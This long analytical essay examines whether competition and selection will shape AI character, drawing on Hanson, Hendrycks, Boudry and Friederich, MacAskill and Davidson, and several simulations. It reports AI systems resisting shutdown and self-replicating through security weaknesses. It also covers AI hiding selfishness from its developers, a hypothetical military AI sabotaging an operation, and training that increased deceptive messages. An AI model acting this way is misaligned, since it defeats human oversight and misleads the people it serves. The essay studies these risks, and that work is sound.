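In a 2024 talk, Hanson said he was "scared" about cultural drift. In The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), he connected it with falling birth rates, and he made the argument again in *Cultural Drift* (2026), a short conference talk. He expects the population to shrink, innovation to stop, and insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, to dominate the world within a few centuries. This is arithmetically possible, since the Amish would number 8 billion in about 310 to 400 years at their recent rates of growth. But that growth would have to continue through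 14 doublings, and Vallinder cites an assessment that growth may be slowing in some fast-growing religious groups.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that innovation will collapse. UN projections have the world's population peaking around 2080, and nobody can reliably extend them for another century or two. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, says its results are not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size, though Hanson says Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. AI could also replace the missing researchers. Hanson doubts that cheap human-level AI will arrive in the 50 to 100 years before innovation falters, but AI's rapid progress makes this doubt look weak.

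*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced a liberal culture that had few children, selection would be working normally. Hanson regrets the loss of liberal values and innovation, but these are losses by the standards of his own culture. This objection seems right, since someone can dislike the idea of an Amish world without believing that cultural evolution has broken down.

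Falling birth rates also do not clearly show that cultural selection is weak. When small families spread in Italy, cultural selection strongly favoured a norm that left the people who held it with fewer descendants. Hanson counts this as failure because he judges a culture by whether it and the people who carry it keep reproducing.

Hanson and Assadi disagree less about the long run, in which both expect competition to regain its force unless something stops it. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicted that continued selection would eventually produce descendants, biological or artificial, who knowingly valued having more descendants. He saw no way to prevent this except a strong government over the whole of civilisation, and he feared that such a government would slowly rot.

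Hanson, however, wants cultures to become more adaptive. In *the end of culture*, he proposes learning to steer culture, starting with company cultures, where success would be profitable. AI might also help. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* points out that people could make digital workers faster than the economy grows, which would drive their wages down to subsistence and intensify selection among them.

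In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalism will shape AI cultures, provided people neither shield AIs from the market nor force them to follow human culture. A reader's comment objects that the obvious adaptation for AIs would be to cut people out. Hanson's proposal needs an answer to this objection, because a civilisation can be good at surviving without having any people in it.

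### Whether patience can protect values

Even if competition regains its force, it might select for patience and leave other values alone. Assadi credits this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who developed it in 2013. A group that wants to fill the universe with art and a group that only wants to expand would both need resources first. Patient artists would therefore behave just like the expanders until rivals could no longer threaten them, and only then make art. Competition would eliminate impatient artists but would not favor expanders over patient ones.

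Suppose each group starts with half the world's wealth, and wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. If the artists spend enough on art to reduce their growth to 4 per cent, they have 28 per cent of the total after a century. If they put off making art, they still have half.

Vallinder cites research in which patience was strongly associated with income per person. This is some evidence that patience raises income, although wealth may itself make people more patient. Vallinder also describes Hanson's argument that people who plan for the distant future will come to dominate it because they put more effort into influencing it.

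But the artists have to keep their values while they wait, and they will have to hand over to successors, who may be children, new members or new AI systems. Checking what each successor values takes resources and may mean turning down the most capable candidates. Expanders who care only that their successors are powerful can skip the checks. If checking slows the artists' growth by one percentage point a year, they again end up with 28 per cent of the world's wealth, this time without having made any art. If they skip the checks and 1 per cent of their wealth passes each year to heirs who don't care about art, only 18 per cent of the world's wealth is still set aside for art after a century.

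History gives this reply some support. The kibbutz founders' descendants cared less about socialism than the founders had, and some countries became influential by founding colonies that later broke away from them. The most powerful societies today are not the ones that control their members' values most tightly. But all these cases involve human successors, whose values are hard to check or copy. If checking came to require almost no effort, the patient artists would lose little by it.

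They would still need a time when they could safely stop competing. If rivals always threatened them, they would put off making art forever, and an observer could not tell them from the expanders.

### Locking values in with AI

AI could make values much easier to preserve. According to Vallinder's summary, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, it could keep an institution pursuing the same goals into the far future.

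The goals have to survive as information, and computers are good at preserving information. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a text, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in any year, and repairs a damaged copy from the other two. It loses the text only if at least two copies are damaged in the same year, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three would have to be damaged, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million.

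Ensuring that AI systems actually pursue those goals, known as the alignment problem, is harder. Forethought suspects that people could solve it adequately with enough time and effort, since they can test AI systems in many simulated situations and may learn to read their thoughts directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave open whether people will solve it. Vallinder warns that if they fail, the values that become fixed could be ones nobody intended.

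The institution must also be able to prevent disruption, and AGI could remove several of the usual causes:

- Leaders die, and their successors want something else. Caplan considers this the greatest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AGI systems need not age.
- Soldiers and officials turn against a regime. An army of AI systems loyal to the regime would not.
- New technology favours new values, as farming favoured acceptance of hierarchy. This would stop if there were no more transformative technologies to invent.
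- Rival states compete. This would end if one state gained control of the world.

Ending competition between states is the most important of these, because a government could store its values perfectly and still lose to a faster-growing rival with different ones. Lock-in therefore still depends on one of Assadi's three conditions. AGI might help bring one about by giving the first country to develop it a decisive lead. Even then, departments, companies and AI systems inside a world state could keep competing for resources, and selection could continue among them.

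Vallinder warns against early lock-in partly because people often depend on practices that no individual could have designed. A party of explorers who set out in 1860 ran out of food in the interior of Australia. Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo, and the explorers learned to find the plant and bake the bread themselves. But they didn't know the elaborate preparation that makes nardoo safe and digestible, and some starved while eating it. People who design permanent institutions could similarly leave out something essential.

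Vallinder also cites historians who trace the Industrial Revolution partly to Europe's division into rival states, which let persecuted thinkers move from one to another. A democratic world government might leave too little room for such differences. Vallinder notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, no country let researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test the vaccines developed in early 2020. Hanson has a similar worry about elites who all share the same norms.

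Vallinder proposes locking in only features that prevent worse kinds of lock-in and help people discover better arrangements. Enforcing them would be difficult, because a rule that stops any country from dominating the world needs somebody strong enough to uphold it, and they might abuse that strength.

*On the emergence of history's reins* argues that a powerful group or coalition could deliberately steer the future once its members understood long-term consequences, cared about them and could coordinate, and that somebody will very likely reach this point eventually. AI could help. For example, temporary AI negotiators could read both sides' secrets, work out an agreement and then be deleted.

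The essay acknowledges that AI could also leave less room for choice. A company today can honour its owners' and employees' values and still make a profit, partly because its competitors are far from perfectly efficient too. If AI made those competitors much more efficient, the company might have to give up anything unprofitable.

### Whether institutions will still need people

Some AI researchers argue that competition has served people fairly well only because institutions needed them. Firms need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and governments need taxpayers. A country that left its people hungry and illiterate would be poorer and weaker than its neighbours, so competition gave rulers a reason to look after their people.

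If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, governments would lose an economic reason to invest in people. Suppose a government collects an extra 15 in tax from higher wages for every 10 it spends on schools. If automation cuts wage taxes by nine tenths, the same spending brings in only 1.5, and a rival that builds data centres instead grows faster. The government may still fund schools because voters want them, but it would fall behind by doing so. Firms and ministries that keep people in charge would face similar pressure. Researchers call the result *gradual disempowerment*, because people could lose influence through a series of reasonable decisions, without any AI system rebelling.

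Political power might follow economic power. *On the emergence of history's reins* points out that elites have less reason to share power when they no longer need workers' cooperation to create wealth.

History supports only part of this argument. Plantation owners needed the labour of enslaved people and treated them brutally, so being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work or leave. Parliament later freed those people, although they had no votes in Britain. Moral conviction can therefore protect people who have little economic power, if enough voters share it. But Britain needed those voters' work and taxes, and full automation would weaken their position too.

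People might also keep control through the law. They could still vote and own shares in automated companies, and AI advisers could help them understand a complicated bill or notice when an official was misleading them. Because the change would be gradual, they would have time to pass protective laws while they still had the power. These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but they only partly answer the argument about competition. A country that kept people in charge of its factories and army might fall behind one that did not, so it would need an agreement with its rivals or a defence strong enough to ignore them.

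People who lost control might still live comfortably under institutions they could no longer change, but only as long as the AI systems running those institutions continued to value their welfare.

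## Arguments about whether AI character can survive selection

Even AI systems with good values would protect people only as long as later systems kept those values. Developers choose what to train each model to do, but customers and rivals influence which models have successors. If that influence is strong enough, selection could determine a model's character even though a company wrote it down.

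### How one model's traits reach the next

Companies usually build a new model by reusing data, training methods and written rules from earlier models and changing some of them, so new models resemble older ones without being identical. Some models influence later ones more than others do. A model that customers like earns money for a successor, and competitors imitate whatever seems to have made it popular. Models also write text that people post online, and companies collect it to train later models.

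This last route can reduce variety. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes training language models from scratch over many generations, using text from earlier generations. The text was made up of logical expressions, which a computer can check for correctness. Quality improved at first, but the output became less diverse, and adding fresh real data slowed this decline in diversity without stopping it. The experiment did not compare different companies' models, but if companies train on one another's output, their models may grow more alike, leaving fewer differences for competition to act on.

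### Characters that spread through text

A language model predicts text, so it can produce the words of many characters. Companies train it to play a helpful assistant, but a user's wording can bring out another character. Some flattery may arise this way, because the model produces the sort of character it predicts that user would be talking to.

Characters that people talk about have an advantage. Some users have met a chatbot character, often called Nova, that claims to want to keep existing and asks them to spread the word. They post the conversations, which enter later training data, and other users learn to expect such a character. Users would probably post fewer conversations with an equally common character that asked them to delete the conversation and never mention it. If they posted one in ten conversations with the first character and one in a thousand with the second, the first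 would leave a hundred times as much text for later models to learn from.

Characters can also pass from one company's models to another's without either company intending it. Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, later appeared in Meta's Llama models, though some users were deliberately trying to bring it out. Developers can filter training data and train models away from unwanted characters, and a few striking examples do not show how strong the selection pressure is when they do.

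### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified these as the conditions for natural selection.
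2. Competition may be strong enough to override what developers want. Firms and armies that hand decisions to AI will outperform those that do not, and if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less scrupulous ones that beat them.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish systems, meaning those that behave in ways that spread their own traits at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.
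4. The usual causes of cooperation will not protect people. Returning favours makes sense only while people have something to offer, and AI systems are not our relatives. Groups made up entirely of AI systems might also outcompete groups that include people.
5. AI systems will think faster than people and go through generations much more quickly, so people may be unable to correct the result.

Hendrycks illustrates the third step with two AI agents working for rival companies. One is told not to break the law, and the other is told only not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will tend to do better. Similarly, a system that is harder to switch off will usually last longer.

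The first step is sound, but Lewontin's conditions imply only that some traits will spread, not which ones. The second step has some historical support. Early chess programs followed rules that people could read. Developers replaced such programs with neural networks that they understand much less well, because the networks performed better. Competition has thus already led developers to give up a safety property that most of them would presumably have liked to keep.

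The third step is the weakest, because "selfish" can mean two things. A model that spreads because it helps its customers is selfish only in the broad sense that any successful product is. The danger comes from systems that seek power or resist being switched off, so the argument works only if buyers and developers would favour those systems in particular. Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable, and suggests designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

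### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects.

| | Typical natural selection | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
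| Source of new variants | Random and mostly small changes | Deliberate changes, some of them large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

The last row matters most to their argument. People made many kinds of dog meek by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Those dogs met Lewontin's conditions, since they varied, inherited traits and reproduced at different rates, yet they became less selfish. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated too, since people decide which ones to develop and release.

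Boudry and Friederich claim that selection by people with foresight produces whatever traits those people select for, which need not include selfishness. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, though. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and accidents are expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than a reactor and so can fail in many more ways. Developers also understand less about how it works, but plant breeders likewise worked without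 knowing about DNA, and some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

The comparison with airlines is only partly reassuring. Airline customers are on the plane, so they have good reason to pay for safety. But a customer who uses an AI system to defraud a stranger gets what they wanted, while someone else is harmed. Market pressure for safety is weaker in such cases, and regulation has to make up the difference.

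A further objection is that an AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain how it became selfish. This is a fair answer to the evolutionary argument, but as they acknowledge, it does not rule out deceptive AI that arises in some other way.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case, that of *feral* AI systems, which would copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money over many generations. Selection would probably favour self-preservation and resistance to being switched off in such systems, though this is not certain because very capable systems might plan their own successors. Friederich is much more worried about AI in general than Boudry, according to Boudry's summary of their paper,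 *The Selfish Machine*.

Even if the domestication argument is right, the values developers write down may not last. The shopkeepers who began to open on Sundays each acted with foresight, but together they produced a result none of them wanted. Companies could likewise keep full control over their models and still, through a series of sensible decisions, make them less honest than any company would have liked.

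### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI". According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think AI agents may soon meet all the criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeding, in which people control which systems multiply, from an ecosystem, in which selection arises without human control. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but they think the world is closer to feral AI than Boudry does.

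One of their arguments is that farmers mostly bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not affect whether people could control them. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that has kept people in control of other species. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replies that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. That comparison is weak because a chess program can only play chess.

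They also argue that no single breeder is in charge. Once a company lets people download a model, thousands of users can modify and copy it. A social media platform may favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour ones that get past filters. Boudry points out that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders, who wanted different things. This variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. He concedes that some users will select for harmful traits, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes the harm to those users' intentions.

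The tobacco example is a better reply to Hendrycks than to the worry that AI values will be selected rather than chosen. Tobacco companies controlled their product at every stage, and it was still harmful. A company that wanted its model to be honest could lose customers to one that made its model addictive, without any AI system escaping human control.

How close AI is to becoming feral depends partly on what counts as human control. In Tierra, a computer simulation, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasitic programs evolved among them. In the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code, and the more successful versions produce further versions. Müller and colleagues see this system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people set the programming tests that determine which versions succeed.

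*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeding itself can fail, because developers can test only a system's outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million tasks. A developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. If customers give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will fail dangerously about 100 times a day.

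They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security weaknesses. Such copying removes one obstacle to evolution, though they do not call it evolution. Attempts to eradicate such systems could make matters worse, because imperfect controls would favour the copies best at evading them, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

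In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry responds that breeders have always selected on outward traits. They have, but a breeder's mistake usually affected one herd or crop, whereas a company may give the same model to hundreds of millions of people. Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects that some will eventually get loose and that well-behaved AI will help contain them, as security software contains computer viruses.

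Both sides therefore want to prevent feral AI and disagree mainly about how urgent this is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone defines measurable thresholds.

### Consumers and armies as buyers

If people select AI models the way breeders select animals, the models' character depends on what people reward. In Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen compares consumers and armies as buyers of AI. A consumer who likes a model tends to buy the next one from the same company, and the revenue helps the company make more models like it. This favours useful models, and flattering ones as well. Armies want models that are effective, including at killing, and they place an extreme value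 on obedience.

Cowen considers these pressures "relatively benign". An obedient military model is dangerous mainly because of the people who might give it orders, and a large consumer market could act as a counterweight.

Whether consumers can have that effect depends on how companies build military models. If an army and the public use the same model, a company that made it obey every order would risk upsetting its other customers. If the army gets a separate version, consumers' preferences hardly affect it. The two markets can then keep different norms indefinitely, like two villages with no migration between them.

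Flattery may also do more harm than Cowen's description suggests. Customers reward what pleases them at the time, and someone given bad advice may not find out for years, if ever. An honest model could therefore lose customers who would have preferred honesty if they could have recognised it.

### The objection that competition will wash character out

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson think that choosing AI character well is among the most valuable things people can do today. In *The importance of AI character* (2026), they compare the decisions AI systems may face with one made in 1983 by Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. An AI system might have to decide whether to help a general who wants a new regiment to be loyal to him alone.

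A central objection, in their view, is that outside pressures will erase any choices developers make about character today. The first pressure is competition for customers, public approval and military power. It may force all leading companies to build similar models that are as helpful as possible, flatter their users and never refuse military requests. Or it may lead companies to let customers choose the character they want. Either way, the developer's own preferences would have little effect.

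The second pressure comes from users' instructions. An AI system's character makes little difference to a task with one correct answer. A user who wants to seize power can ignore the system's objections, split the plan into harmless-looking tasks or retrain the model. People may also keep making the larger decisions. An AI adviser could encourage a company to devote more of its computing power to safety research, but the managers would decide, and market conditions would probably influence them more than the advice.

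MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures considerably narrow what developers can achieve, but give four reasons to think that important choices remain. All four depend on training giving a model roughly the character its developers intended, and some critics doubt that it will do so for much more capable systems.

### How much room competition leaves

Firms with very different cultures can succeed in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ noticeably in character. MacAskill and Davidson expect only a handful of companies to lead in powerful AI, and at the crucial time one may have no close competitor. AI may also advance too quickly for the market to eliminate choices that reduce profits only slightly. A country with a large military lead could likewise be selective about the character of its AI systems.

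Users also leave some room for choosing an AI's character, since they often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI system how to vote may have only weak views and be happy with many kinds of answer.

In models of selection, a trait with a small competitive disadvantage can last much longer than one with a large disadvantage. Suppose an honest AI model has half the market, and its honesty makes its customer base grow 1 per cent less than its rival's with each new generation of models. Its share would take about 220 generations to fall to 10 per cent. With a 20 per cent disadvantage, it would take about ten.

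But imitation could be much faster. Managers who see a competitor gaining customers may copy its model's character long before they lose much of the market. MacAskill and Davidson themselves expect the leading companies to copy what seems to work. With so few companies, a few such decisions could remove most of the variety in AI character.

A company far ahead of its competitors would have more freedom, but it would probably have got there by competing. If it had made its model less cautious to gain the lead, it would have to reverse that choice once it was safe. The patient artists in Shulman and Christiano's argument face the same difficulty, because they have to keep their values while behaving like everyone else.

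### Cheap changes and rare situations

Some changes to AI character could bring large benefits at almost no cost to the AI company. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI system that encourages users to think about their values. Users might find this mildly annoying but would be unlikely to switch to another company. Changing how the AI behaves in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, should cost the company especially little, because customers almost never see that behaviour.

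Suppose one customer in a million asks an AI for help with an illegal seizure of power, and every such customer leaves when the AI refuses. The company loses 0.0001 per cent of its customers. In models of cultural selection, a norm with so small a disadvantage declines very slowly even if it brings the company no benefit, so competition would not prevent the company from keeping it.

But competition would not maintain the norm either. If a later round of training accidentally removed the refusal, sales would barely change, customers would have nothing to complain about, and ordinary testing might miss the change. Such behaviour can drift, as a custom can disappear from a small population by chance. Developers would have to check for it deliberately in every new model, and competition might lead them to spend less on those checks.

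Rare behaviour can also come under strong selection if one buyer is large enough. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a military AI system judges an operation unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the developer of building an ideological weapon, and the army switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. The company would lose its whole military market over a single incident. Buyers can also act before any incident, because they can read a company's published rules and ask what its model would do.

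### Expectations that sustain themselves

The public has not yet settled on what to expect from AI. People who get used to models with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with something wrong, while people who get used to AI as a tool may find it natural for a model to help with anything legal. MacAskill and Davidson think either expectation could become stable, because companies would build what people expected and so reinforce it. Early choices can also persist because laws, training data and employees' habits preserve them, and because each generation of AI systems will help develop the next.

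Competition between a norm of refusing unethical requests and a norm of obeying them is a case of equilibrium selection, with a tipping point between the two. Suppose some customers want an AI system to refuse such requests, and the rest want it to obey. A company whose system always obeys loses 1 per cent of the first group each year because of scandals. A company whose system refuses loses 3 per cent of the second group each year, because refusals are more frequent than scandals. Refusing therefore loses fewer customers than obeying only if more than three quarters of customers want it. Below that share, a company has a commercial reason to abandon the norm of refusing, even if its managers believe in it.

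Early action is valuable in such a case because it's easier to establish an expectation than to overturn one. A few companies acting together could push a market past the tipping point, though one small company probably could not. But punishment and habit can also sustain a useless or harmful norm, and a rule that seems wise in 2026 may be hard to change once people have built laws and products around it.

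Competition between markets can still end a norm that is stable within one of them. Customers in one country might insist on ethical AI while another country's government insists on obedient AI. If obedient AI gave the second country a stronger army, the first might give up its norm even though its citizens still supported it.

### Settling demands in advance

As AI systems become more powerful, governments will want to know what those systems will and won't do. The US government will not accept a system that might try to overthrow it, and China's leaders will not want foreign armies to have systems that would help overthrow them. MacAskill and Davidson expect such demands to arrive suddenly and cause conflict. A government might take over a company, or a weaker country might threaten to attack a rival's data centres because it fears what the rival's AI would do.

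One proposal is *compromise alignment*, which means working out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful actors would accept, getting their agreement and, ideally, letting them verify that AI systems comply. For example, two rival countries might negotiate rules that prevent either side's AI from helping to depose the other's government. A military model might follow rules that both main political parties had approved, so that its refusals would surprise nobody.

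This proposal could change the selection pressure. In the models, a norm that disadvantages the people who follow it can become worthwhile if they agree on a penalty for breaking it. If every army accepted the same limits, a company would not lose military customers by building those limits into its AI. Such an agreement would also be a limited version of the strong coordination that Assadi thinks could prevent a future that nobody chose.

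The resulting values would count as chosen under the counterfactual test, because the dominant actors would have decided on them together, but they might not be good. Governments might readily agree that AI should never help to remove a government, which would protect dictators as well as democracies. People with little power might have no say, just as the Hanseatic League had none at Westphalia, where the princes refused to accept it as a party.

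Enforcement would be difficult too. A government could publicly approve the common rules but give its army a model built without them. Unless other countries could detect that model, as monitoring stations detect banned CFCs in the air, they would have reason to build one as well.

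## What simulations and experiments with AI under competition found

Researchers can study how strongly competition would change AI character by letting people or AI systems compete in a simulation and watching what spreads. Each result depends on what the researchers built into the simulation. Some of these studies include real selection, in which more successful variants replace less successful ones, while others only train a model towards a goal.

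### Two habits of using AI

Cultural group selection might act on the way people use AI, even if AI systems stay the same. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares people who use AI as a *complement*, asking it for suggestions but doing the work themselves, with people who use it as a *substitute*, letting it produce most of the work.

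The simulation extends a model that Henrich published in 2004 to explain how skills build up over generations. In each generation:

1. Everyone finds the most skilled person within reach and tries to learn from them.
2. Most learners fall short and a few do better than their teacher. Their results form a curve that peaks at a distance α below the teacher's skill and has a spread of β.
3. AI reduces both α and β, so its users make smaller errors but also vary less. Substitution reduces both more than complement use does.
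4. Each person meets someone else at random and may adopt that person's habit of using AI. The greater the other person's skill, the likelier this is.

The table shows the calculation for one generation of 1,000 people. Without AI, α is set to 1 and β to 0.5. Using AI as a complement cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, and using it as a substitute cuts both by half, as in the paper's main comparison.

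| | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average learner compared with the teacher | −0.71 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| Best of 1,000 learners compared with the teacher | +2.74 | +2.76 | +1.37 |

On average, people who use AI as a substitute end up closest to the teacher, so others copy the habit. But the best learner in each generation teaches the next, and a population of substitute users produces much weaker teachers, which slows the whole population's progress.

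In a mixed population of 1,000, substitute use of AI took over. Zhong and colleagues also simulated substitute and complement use in separate populations, each starting with 10 per cent of people using AI that way. The population with substitute users had higher median skill at first, but the one with complement users overtook it after 18 generations.

They then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One started without AI, one with some complement users and one with some substitute users. In a single run, with 85 per cent of encounters inside a person's own group, complement use eventually spread through all three. The limited contact between groups held substitution back long enough for the complement group to pull ahead, and outsiders then copied its more skilled members.

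That run makes the condition look easier to meet than it is. When Zhong and colleagues varied the boundary over 100 runs, complement use spread only if more than about 90 per cent of encounters were kept within the group. Below that level it sometimes rose by chance, but substitution later displaced it. The remaining encounters were with people drawn from all the groups, including a person's own, so with three equal groups and a 90 per cent boundary, only about 7 encounters in 100 were with outsiders. This condition is hard to meet when people pick up their AI habits from the same websites.

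According to the settings printed for the successful run, both habits reduced α by the same 20 per cent, which would leave substitute users with no advantage to give up. The settings behind the 90 per cent threshold do give them a slight advantage, so the threshold is the better guide.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated Henrich's original model, and that experiments with AI have mostly measured single pieces of work rather than learning over generations. Their result also depends on AI making people's work more alike. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) give an example of the opposite, AlphaGo, which beat human players at the board game Go with strategies alien to human tradition. If AI gave its users more ideas than they would have had alone, substitution might no longer slow a population down.

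If complement use won in this simulation, it would be a selected norm, because it would have spread through people copying one another, with more skilled people more likely to be copied. The simulated people cannot agree on a rule, whereas a university might require students to write their own first drafts. Such a rule could protect variation without any boundary between groups.

### Values that persist without competition

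AI could also affect people's values even if nobody copies successful people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people with personal assistants that learn their values and reflect them back. In each period, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fraction *λ* of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction *a* of the way towards that estimate and a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that best suit present conditions.

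When those conditions change steadily, the equations imply that a user's values lag behind them by (1 + a/λ)/w periods, ignoring chance and the influence of friends. If w is 0.1, the lag is 10 periods without an assistant and 30 with one, taking a as 0.2 and λ as 0.1. If the assistant updated its picture five times as fast (λ = 0.5), the lag would be 14 periods.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the danger as value lock-in and favour assistants that adapt. Their simulation assumes that some values suit the conditions best. They say this is not an ethical claim, and a person may have good reason to resist what their society currently rewards. In the simulation, old values last even though they haven't outcompeted other values and nobody has decided to keep them, so a value that survives the arrival of AI may have been neither chosen nor selected.

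### A market that selected instructions

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), is the clearest demonstration of selection on AI systems. They set up markets of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions involving five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one with a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

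In both markets, agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged agents 1 unit for each token, a short piece of text, they produced. In a comparison without money, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. They ran each version ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

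| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that produced 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. One that produced 160 lost 60 units a round and lasted until the seventeenth. The instructions that spread were to answer at once and show no working. Agents make more mistakes when they skip the working, so accuracy collapsed even though it had no effect on an agent's payoff.

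The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how the market paid them, so none of them could have planned this. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. When agents were replaced at random instead, accuracy tended to rise, though not by a statistically significant amount. Rewording alone may make instructions more thorough, and the charge for tokens was strong enough to reverse any such tendency.

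The collapse was partly a result of how Pilgrim and colleagues designed the experiment. They chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that models calculate better when they write out their steps, and their imaginary customers paid even for wrong answers. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was right one time in ten, but they may not notice when legal or medical advice gets slightly worse.

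This is real selection, though it acts on instructions rather than on the values a model learns in training. People set the market's rules, so Boudry and Friederich could fairly reply that the agents were domesticated rather than feral. But setting the rules did not preserve accuracy. A developer that rewarded brief answers could likewise remove an honest habit from its model, such as explaining doubts, without deciding to.

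### Training models to win approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training models to please an audience affects their honesty. They had two small, freely available models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, they compared each trained model with its original on new items and had a separate model check the messages for deception.

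The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50 per cent of contests against its original.

| Setting and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
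| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but in one sales pitch the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts.

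The study's best-known figures are harder to interpret because most of them pair results from different models. The abstract reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that a trained Llama model won 56.3 per cent of its contests, but that model's deception rose by only 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise came from another Llama model, trained with text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same pairings. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement and 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from the same model.

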